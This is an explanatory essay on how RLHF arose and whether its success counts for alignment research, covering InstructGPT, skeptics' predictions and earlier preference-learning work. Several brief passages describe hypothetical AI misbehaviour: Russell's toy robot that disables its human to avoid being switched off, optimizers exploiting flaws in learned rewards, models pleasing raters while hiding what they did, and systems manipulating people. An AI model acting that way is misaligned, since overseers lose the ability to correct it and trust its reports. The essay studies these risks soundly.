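# Does the success of RLHF credit ordinary engineering or dedicated alignment research?

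## What RLHF is and what it means to credit someone for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. In the early 2020s, AI companies made RLHF a standard step in building chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of its modern form came from researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind who worried that AI systems more capable than people might not do what people intend. Work on that problem is called alignment research. People still dispute whether the success of RLHF counts for or against such research.

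### From predicting text to answering a request

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developer trains only to predict the next word of a text, mostly on pages from the internet. This training doesn't reward the model for answering anyone. When OpenAI gave its base model GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced a list of similar prompts about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compared this with the output of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained with RLHF, which began "People went to the moon". GPT-3's output is a sensible prediction, since a line like that prompt may well appear in a list of similar lines on a web page. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions*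 (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants done.

A base model often already contains the knowledge needed for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) prompts a large base model from Meta with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with RLHF and other tuning gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

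Base models do not always fail to follow instructions. Users could get GPT-3 to do many tasks with a carefully built prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, even without such a prompt, GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code about half the time. Newer base models are even more flexible, as Lambert notes in the slides for *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). But base models lack the reliability that a product needs.

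### The recipe

The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues set out the three steps that other developers then copied.

RLHF begins with example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the desired responses to about 13,000 prompts, which came from customers and the contractors. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model still predicts the next word, but it now trains only on good answers to requests, so it learns to answer them. This method has two drawbacks: somebody has to write every example, and the model learns to copy particular answers without any signal about what makes one answer better than another.

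Next, the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a piece of text and returns a number predicting how much people would like it. Many people who could not write a good short story can tell which of two is better, so this kind of judgment is easier to collect. It also suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as OpenAI's goal of helpful, tactful answers. Lambert attributes the appeal of RLHF to its usefulness for such hard-to-specify problems.

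The last step is reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without any human labels, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A term in the training objective, the KL penalty, keeps the model close to where it started, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment and a model optimized too hard for its score will produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and training on those.

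Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer word by word, while RLHF grades the whole response and also gives the model examples of what to avoid. Both use little computing compared with the original training. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI suggested that because this share is so small, the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had.

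People use the name "RLHF" loosely, which matters when assigning credit. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), an essay by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, one reader pointed out that some people reserve the term for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others include simpler methods, such as fine-tuning on the outputs that reviewers rated highest. Anyone who credits RLHF with all the progress from GPT-3 to a working chatbot is also crediting supervised fine-tuning, which has its own history. By 2026 chatbot training involved still more methods, so a good chatbot was not evidence about RLHF alone. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check such as a passed test instead of a reward model.

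### Two readings of one success

Skeptics of alignment research can argue that RLHF was ordinary product engineering. OpenAI was selling access to a model that often ignored what its customers asked for. Fortune (2022) called this an alignment problem in the company's sole commercial product, but skeptics can call it a product defect, which companies routinely fix. OpenAI fixed it with contractors, labeled data and a training run, and didn't need a theory of superintelligence. If alignment turns out to be this kind of work, then research programs devoted to it were unnecessary, because the normal business of making a product work would have covered it.

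The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *AI Alignment is the Default*, holds a general version of this view. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why airplanes crash. They find metal fatigue in an engine, mandate inspections, and go on to the next problem. Decker expects the same with AI, and adds that the techniques that make a model capable are the ones that make it aligned. RLHF fits that argument about as well as any example could, since a single procedure made GPT-3 both more useful and better behaved.

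Defenders of alignment research point to who did the work. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and OpenAI announced it as the first time its alignment research, by then several years old, had gone into its product. On this reading, the skeptics' own example counts against their view that people who worry about future machines would produce nothing useful, since those people produced a method that every major chatbot developer later adopted.

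Both accounts are based on facts, but their conclusions don't follow from those facts. The people who made the fix could have been indispensable even though it was engineering. Alignment researchers did make it, but others might have done so without them, and it may not address the danger those researchers had in mind. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, takes a third position in *What just happened?* (2026). He agrees with the field's defenders that alignment researchers did this work, but argues that it advanced AI capabilities and counts it against the field.

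### Four questions that can have different answers

The dispute is easier to judge as four questions, about origin, kind, replaceability and sufficiency.

**Origin** concerns who did the work and why. The best evidence for the defenders would be papers and plans from before RLHF had any commercial value, in which the people who built it gave future AI as their reason. Announcements from 2022 are weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI had a product to promote and some interest in describing an improvement to it as alignment. The skeptics' case would be much stronger if someone outside the safety field had already combined comparisons, a learned reward and reinforcement learning in a large neural network, or was about to. Partial precedents count for less, because every method has them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces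 the parts of RLHF to control theory, psychology and the economics of preference, with roots as far back as a logic textbook of 1662. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier systems that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story generation.

The question of **kind** is whether a team that cared only about its product would have done the same work. Ngo thinks so, and finds very little in the RLHF papers to distinguish them from the output of a "prescient capabilities-maximizer". That comparison depends heavily on the word "prescient". Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who recalled expecting the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and who concluded afterwards that a real chatbot needs it. So a leader in the field wanted RLHF for product reasons once it worked, which supports the skeptics on kind, but he had not foreseen its success. Choices that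 make little commercial sense would be evidence for the defenders. For example, OpenAI's team also used RLHF to summarize whole books, a task that Ouyang and colleagues value for alignment because people find the results hard to evaluate directly. Such choices would support the defenders on kind if they shaped the method itself, but the skeptics if they were confined to side projects.

**Replaceability** concerns how soon others would have done the work and what they would have done instead. It is distinct from kind, since a product team might do exactly the same work five years later. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had contributed nothing. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that by the same objection, scaling up language models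 would have been pointless too. That reply seems right, because others would eventually have made most discoveries, and credit for them is largely credit for making them sooner.

The skeptics' case here would be strongest if unconnected groups had reached RLHF at about the same time, or if a simpler substitute, such as supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues, had worked nearly as well. It also helps their case that RLHF takes little computing power, so any company able to train a GPT-3 could have added the step once it knew the step was worthwhile. A long gap before anyone else tried would favor the defenders. Deciding which groups count as unconnected takes some care. Another commenter in the same discussion refused to treat the AI company Anthropic as an independent case because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The answer affects blame as well as credit. If RLHF was coming anyway,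 alignment researchers did little to speed up AI by developing it. Those who want to praise them for the method and excuse them for its effects have to use the same estimate of how likely it was to be developed without them.

The remaining question is **sufficiency**, whether the method solves the problem that alignment researchers were worried about, including for systems more capable than people. RLHF depends on raters who can tell good output from bad. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly face the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and they present RLHF as a building block for proposals that would. Researchers' opinions have since diverged. *No, alignment isn't solved* (Transformer, 2026) reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. Leike, by then at Anthropic, told Transformer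 that the field was still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman.

Scott Alexander's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026) uses a parable to question whether RLHF is sufficient. Slow-witted demons enslave a man and beat him for every mistake they notice, until he stops making mistakes that they notice. They then plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength. His good conduct so far is weak evidence of what the copies will do once beatings no longer work. Decker would say that engineers will patch new problems as they appear, which assumes that they will notice the problems in time and still be able to patch them. The case for sufficiency would be stronger if models behaved well on tasks that people cannot check, even with every opportunity to cheat, and weaker if they pleased their raters while hiding what they had done.

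The skeptics' case depends more than the defenders' on RLHF working on stronger systems. If it fails on those systems, there may still be work for dedicated alignment research, regardless of how RLHF came about. A defender can accept that RLHF is insufficient and still call it the field's best achievement.

### Two senses of "ordinary engineering"

Much of the argument over credit depends on what "ordinary engineering" means. It can describe the work, as something a team would do simply to make its product useful and reliable, or it can describe the motive of the people doing it. "Dedicated alignment research" nearly always describes a motive, meaning that people chose the work because they expected it to help make future, more capable AI act as intended. The same project can therefore be ordinary engineering in the first sense and also dedicated alignment research.

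Much of the work behind InstructGPT was routine. The team screened contractors, wrote labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data when they deploy them. They say their purpose was different, because those companies want a model that performs well on their own use case, while the Alignment team wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. That distinction concerns motive, so it doesn't answer skeptics who say the work itself was ordinary engineering.

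In one part of the project, the same change to the training code served both ordinary engineering and alignment research. RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. The team reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. A product manager would have asked for the same fix, because customers want those abilities. Ouyang and colleagues had a further reason, which was that a high alignment tax might keep developers from adopting a technique and so give them an incentive to leave highly capable future systems unaligned.

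A skeptic who shows that the work was routine has not shown that people did it for the product, or that a product team would have done it as soon. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that work done for alignment reasons would not have happened without them. Ngo recalls John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, arguing that WebGPT, a model that browses the web, counted as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined the project for that reason. They may have been sincere, but a company with no interest in alignment would still have had good reason to build such a model.

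## What skeptics and alignment researchers expected, 2014 to 2019

RLHF can vindicate the skeptics of alignment research only if they predicted something like it before it worked. Between 2014 and 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in public against worrying about advanced AI. They made three claims: that the worry is premature because dangerous AI is decades or centuries away, that safety will come with normal development, as it did for cars and airplanes, and that research dedicated to the problem is useless. A person can hold any of these without the others, and only the claim about normal development implies much about where a method like RLHF would come from.

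### Centuries away

Brooks gave one of the longest timetables. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. He argued that deep learning could pick out pictures of cats but gave a machine no goals and no grasp of what a cat is. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his earlier company iRobot, treats a person in its path like any other obstacle.

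Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that people remember. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem in hundreds of years. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, and again in remarks published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

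Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, used school tests to show how far AI had to go. In December 2014 he pointed out that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test, in remarks excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His institute then offered a $50,000 prize for an eighth-grade test. More than 780 teams tried, and none scored above 60 percent on the multiple-choice questions, he told Scientific American for *AI Is Not out to Get Us* in October 2016. He had also asked fellows of the field's main professional association when a computer would be as smart as people in a broad sense. Of the 80 fellows whose answers appear in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it later than that, and 25 percent said never.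 In September 2019 a system from Etzioni's own institute correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade exam.

LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, was milder. According to a commenter in a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he thought that human-level AI was not near, that it would raise important issues once it was near, and that people should discuss those issues but not act yet.

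Alignment researchers answered that their argument did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive or on machines being malicious. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the first point in reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, knew of nobody who feared a malevolent machine. He quoted Russell's explanation of the actual fear. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them, and people may care a great deal about one of those. The problem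 is therefore to give the system the right objective. RLHF is one way of trying to do that, and the skeptics' timetables had no bearing on how to do it.

### Safety as part of building things

Pinker made the fullest case that safety would come with normal development. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he wrote that developers build AI in steps like any other technology, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. He rejected stories in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He argued that such stories refute themselves because they need people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he added that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent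 since their peaks in the early 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

That record is impressive, but it doesn't show that product development produces safety by itself. People whose whole job was safety, including accident investigators, regulators and safety engineers, did much of the work. The method also requires accidents that people survive and learn from. Pinker borrowed Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker used it to describe how AI development already worked, while Russell seems to have meant it as a demand that AI development work that way. In the program of a 2016 conference at NYU, Russell asked for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" toward systems that are provably beneficial.

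Etzioni was less confident than Pinker that machines would get this right without help. In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), he imagined asking an assistant program to reduce his hard drive usage, only for it to delete a dataset that had taken years to assemble. He said that knowing what counts as harm takes common sense, and that no machine had even a little of it. He wanted an off switch on every AI system, and regulation of AI applications but not of research.

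### Was the research a waste of time?

Only Brooks and Ng said so more or less outright. Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". Ng told Splinter that "it's just not productive to work on that right now", and that he wouldn't know how to do it. Pinker came close when he poked fun at the research institutes that "techno-philanthropists" had funded to look for new existential threats.

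LeCun and Etzioni both signed a statement against this view. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". Russell, Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed. The letter covered law and economics as well as computer science, so signing it committed nobody to much. Etzioni went further in his Scientific American interview, calling for research on "AI guardians", AI systems that would monitor other AI systems, such as a program that decides on loans. He had also written a paper with Daniel Weld in 1994 urging AI researchers to work on software agents that avoid doing harm.

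Ng's dismissal is odder because he had already helped develop an idea that Russell later put at the center of his approach to AI safety. In 2000, Ng and Russell published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals from their behavior.

### LeCun's trainable objective

Of the five, LeCun came closest to foreseeing RLHF. His January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, described an AI agent whose objective had two parts. One was a hardwired "safeguard" that nothing could alter, which he called the agent's instinct. The other was a trainable estimate of what the agent's human trainers valued. LeCun noted on the slide that he was "for once" agreeing with Russell.

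LeCun proposed to train this second part by setting two networks against each other. The objective network learns to tell the trainers' actions from the agent's and gives the agent's a higher cost. The agent then learns to lower its cost by acting more like the trainers. This resembles RLHF in outline but uses different data, because LeCun's trainers have to do the task themselves, while raters in RLHF only compare attempts. In these statements, none of the five skeptics proposed training on comparisons. Five months after LeCun's slides, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an experiment that used this kind of training.

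LeCun's slides contain a better forecast about proportions. He compared learning to a cake in which prediction from raw data is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry, because a reward carries a few bits of information and raw data carries millions. InstructGPT's training had similar proportions, with a little reinforcement learning after a great deal of text prediction. However, LeCun also wrote that reinforcement learning without a model of the world works in games but not really in the real world. RLHF is that kind of reinforcement learning and worked in a commercial product, though he was probably thinking of robots more than of text.

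### The 2019 exchange

On September 26, 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, joined the discussion. The transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun, Russell and Bengio did not mention the first experiments with RLHF, which were two years old by then.

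Russell offered a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person will switch the robot off first with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot therefore does better by pressing whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

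LeCun replied that this mattered only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines but gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that nobody builds cars without brakes, and that people would add new terms to an objective that turned out badly, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximizing clicks. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people correcting bad side effects as they emerged.

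By the end of the exchange, the participants agreed on more than its tone suggests. LeCun listed what he took to be common ground, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, that people must be able to update it, and that there should be an easy way to train small parts of it through simple interaction, much as people bring up children. They still disagreed about whether people would always get the chance to correct a flawed objective. Bengio worried that more powerful systems would exploit flaws more easily and leave less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not, given the stakes. People still disagree along roughly the same lines about whether RLHF is sufficient.

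LeCun's remark about simple interaction describes the purpose of RLHF well, but by 2019 it was no longer a prediction. The more prescient comments were warnings. LeCun had suggested that AI systems could set the objectives for other AI systems, like the network that judges outputs in adversarial training. Bengio objected that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that a system optimized against a fixed judge collapses into producing one kind of output unless something else preserves variety. RLHF has this problem, and the KL penalty is the usual remedy. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the model it started from, *r* for the reward model's score and β for the strength of the penalty, RLHF maximizes

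E[*r*] − β KL(π‖π₀) = E[*r*] + β H(π) + β E[log π₀].

H is entropy, a measure of variety, so the penalty includes the kind of term Bengio mentioned. The last term favors outputs that already had a high probability under the starting model.

Russell warned against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in any system that deals with people, because the system would learn to manipulate them. A chatbot trained against a reward model comes close to what he described, since the reward model usually stays fixed during a round of training. Developers can update it between rounds, however, as LeCun would have wanted.

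In 2019 LeCun mentioned in passing that early jetliners lost wings. He developed this into his best-known comparison, between AI and airliners, only in 2023, after ChatGPT, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He told the magazine that nobody would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that decades of careful engineering made airliners safe. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died along the way. LeCun's remark that nobody simply "solves" alignment also dates from 2023. Both remarks restate his view from 2019, but they came too late to count as predictions of RLHF.

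LeCun told TIME that developers should hardwire objectives into an AI system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. RLHF, by contrast, only makes bad outputs less likely. LeCun called making superintelligence safe "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve".

### What alignment researchers expected

The people who took the danger seriously disagreed about human evaluation too. MIRI put little hope in it. Its researchers worked on formal questions, such as how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has no time to compute, or how to design one that lets people correct it. In the NYU program, Yudkowsky wrote that there were fundamental reasons to expect alignment to be hard "even given an intuitively adequate choice of task". He had argued against learned measures of human approval for years. In 2008 he criticized a proposal by the computer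 scientist Bill Hibbard to train AI on signs of human happiness. His example was an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, one of the scenarios Pinker mocked. Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough optimizer would find things that satisfied the learned measure and made nobody happy. His prediction was about superintelligence and left open whether such training would work on a weaker system.

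Russell's group at Berkeley expected AI to learn human goals mostly from behavior. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to work it out from what the person does. While the robot is unsure, it has a reason to accept correction. Russell valued this willingness more than any particular estimate of the reward.

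Christiano proposed in 2015 to train AI directly on people's evaluations of its actions. He has since written that he already expected the simple version to run into trouble, and perhaps to fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because an AI might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to build it anyway, as a first step toward methods that might do better. By his account, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many in alignment, thought human judgments were too expensive. Reinforcement learning often needed millions of reward signals, and at five seconds each, a million judgments would take one person about 35 working weeks. If Christiano is right, RLHF was not obvious to the people best placed to try it, though he was recalling their views in 2023 while defending his own work.

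*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano, John Schulman and two others published in June 2016, treated the human effort needed to judge a system's behavior as a research problem. The group, several of whom worked at Google and OpenAI, wanted to study accidents in ordinary machine learning systems, and used a cleaning robot as their running example. Under the heading of scalable oversight, they asked how to train a system when the judgment that really matters takes too much effort to collect often. An owner could inspect a room carefully, for instance, but not after every sweep of the broom. One of their suggestions was to train a model on the few cases that people had judged, and use it to predict the reward for the rest. That is very nearly a reward model, a year before the first experiment, although it learns from scores and not from comparisons. They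 expected that the approach could be made to work, but warned of a characteristic failure, in which an agent might exploit errors in the learned reward.

### What would count as a hit or a miss

Brooks and Etzioni predicted when dangerous AI might exist, and RLHF is weak evidence about that because it is a method for making chatbots helpful. Ng also made a claim about research, which is easier to test. His claim was wrong if people who worried about distant AI did productive work within years instead of centuries, and the 2017 experiment came 28 months after his interview. Ng could fairly answer that he was talking about machines turning evil, which RLHF on a chatbot doesn't address.

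Pinker wrote that the ability to interpret what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. For language models, this was about half right. If it were fully right, more capable models would simply have done what people meant, and GPT-3 often did not. But a little further training was enough to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, so much of the understanding was probably there already.

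His larger claim, that safety comes with normal development, would be right if product teams came up with RLHF for product reasons or were about to. It would be wrong if the method came from people who feared future AI and others showed little interest until it worked. LeCun shared the claim, but his own design needs a separate test. Only a system that cannot break its built-in guardrails would confirm it, and RLHF does not produce one.

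InstructGPT's training method used none of MIRI's formal theory, so any alignment researcher who thought such theory was necessary for useful progress on existing systems was wrong. Yudkowsky's prediction about superintelligence is harder to judge. It would be wrong if systems far more capable than people, trained mainly on human approval, kept doing what people want. Such systems don't exist yet, so the success of chatbots neither confirms nor refutes it. Russell's group was right that AI should learn its objective from people, but InstructGPT learned from written examples and rankings, not by inferring goals from behavior.

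Christiano's prediction that human evaluation would be affordable was the most clearly correct. He also expected the simple version of RLHF to break down on work whose results people can't judge. He would be wrong about that if RLHF alone kept much more capable systems honest on such work.

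## Learning from human judgments outside the safety field, 2008 to 2019

Other researchers were training machines on people's judgments long before OpenAI and DeepMind published their experiment in June 2017. They worked on games, small robots and translation software, and many wanted people to be able to teach a machine without programming it. Their progress by then is good evidence about how soon someone else would have developed RLHF.

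### Predicting the trainer's score

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) had people teach a program to play Tetris by telling it which of its moves were good. The two researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted a method that would work for trainers who couldn't program, or who couldn't do the task well themselves but could recognize good performance.

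The program learns while it plays. For each place where the falling piece could land, it works out how the move would change 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes. It multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a prediction of how highly the trainer will score the move. It makes the move with the highest prediction, and the trainer presses a key to approve or disapprove. The program then adjusts each weight:

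new weight = old weight + step size × (trainer's score − predicted score) × change in the feature

If the trainer likes a move more than the program predicted, the program raises its predictions for similar moves. It makes no change when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have stopped watching. After training, the program can play alone by choosing moves it predicts the trainer would have approved.

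Nine people trained the program, four of whom had no background in computer science. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while one of the better programs that learned without a human trainer needed 120 games to reach 50. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program any further. Its scores stayed far below those of other methods, which cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

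Tetris gives a trainer time to react to each move. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) also tested a harder task, Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score single actions, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the car's actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. With 19 trainers, it beat a standard reinforcement learning program for the first five attempts, after which a version of the standard program tuned for longer training caught up.

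TAMER already had a central part of RLHF, a model that learns to predict human judgments and guides the program's behavior. It learned from scores for single actions instead of comparisons, and Knox and Stone said it should not count as reinforcement learning in the textbook sense. The program always picks the next action with the highest predicted score, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences. That difference matters less for chatbots than for robots, because a rater who judges a whole response has already seen how it ends.

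### Changing the behavior directly

TAMER assumes that a trainer gives the same action the same score whatever the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (January 2017), five months before the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing the green ones. On its third walk, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and the workers scored each step from −50 to 50. Workers whose dog had previously walked straight through the green gave the first step of that walk an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 when the dog had taken the roundabout route all along, and −10.8 when it had earlier taken the best route.

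People were apparently scoring improvement. Reinforcement learning already had a quantity for this, the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V is the total to expect if the learner acts as usual. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the idea that a trainer's score estimates Q minus V. COACH uses the score directly to change the learner's behavior, without modeling the trainer, so praise makes recent actions more likely and criticism makes them less likely.

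They compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot, which they trained with a Nintendo Wii controller. With TAMER, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later gave it a single, weaker reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because the weaker reward had lowered its model's estimate for that action. With COACH, any reward for an action makes the robot more likely to repeat it. COACH learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned only three of them, but the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and knew how to use it well.

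Like TAMER, RLHF learns to predict people's judgments, so they don't have to watch every attempt, and like COACH, it adjusts the probabilities of the model's actions. Asking for comparisons should also reduce the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues found, since a rater comparing two attempts has less need to remember how the learner used to behave.

### Comparisons in place of scores

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked near Paris, and Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park worked in Germany. Hüllermeier also co-wrote the survey, so he has some stake in this history, but the dates support it, since both papers appeared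 in the proceedings of the same 2011 conference. That the two groups reached the idea at the same time suggests that neither was indispensable to it.

The German group had its program learn a ranking of the possible actions in each situation. In the version that Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues published in 2012, the preferences came from the measured results of simulated runs, so no person had to judge them. The French group's version was closer to RLHF. The group was interested in robot swarms, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and nobody knows what to reward in a single robot. An expert can't demonstrate the right behavior either, but can often say which of two attempts looks better.

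Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, turned such answers into a numerical objective. They described each attempt by a list **u** of the share of time the robot spent in each of the situations that its sensors and motors could distinguish. The program looks for a list of weights **w** such that, for every comparison so far,

**w** · **u**(better) ≥ **w** · **u**(worse) + 1,

with a penalty for each comparison it can't satisfy. The weighted sum then works as a learned reward. The program searches for a new behavior that promises either to beat the best one so far or to teach it something about the expert's taste, shows it to the expert, and repeats.

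One test of APRIL was a simulated cancer treatment. A small neural network with 397 adjustable numbers set the drug dose each month for a year. A higher dose shrank the tumor but made the patient sicker. After each simulated year, a program standing in for the doctor picked the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL did as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with a complete demonstration by an expert. That was very little information, but the program always judged by the same formula, and the task was easy.

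Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had their program ask about pairs of short clips that began from the same situation. They thought a person could judge these more easily than complete runs. Their model of the expert allowed for mistakes. If *d* is the distance between a clip and what the expert would have done, the probability that the expert prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

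P = Φ((*d*₂ − *d*₁) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how error-prone the expert is. When the clips are about equally good, the answer is close to a coin toss. Reward models for chatbots generally use a very similar formula, with a difference in predicted reward where Wilson and colleagues had a difference in distance. On Mountain Car, 50 comparisons that the program chose for their usefulness taught it as much as more than 500 random ones. Here too, a program played the expert.

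By December 2016 there was enough of this research for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues to submit a long survey, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017), half a year before the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Christiano and his co-authors used the name "preference-based reinforcement learning" in their 2017 paper. Safety researchers therefore did not invent the method of learning an objective from comparisons and training a program to do better on it.

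These researchers were also working on the problem that worried Russell, how to give a machine the right objective. Wirth and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-written reward functions because designing them takes a lot of knowledge about each task. They saw this as a practical obstacle and didn't need to fear superhuman AI to want to remove it. This supports the skeptics on the question of kind, at least for the basic idea.

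### Deep networks and the test of independence

Work published after June 2017 is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the safety researchers, because the people who did it may have known of the safety researchers' experiment. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) knew of it, since *Deep TAMER* discusses Christiano and colleagues by name. The paper appeared in September 2017 from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia and the University of Texas at Austin, and Stone was a co-author.

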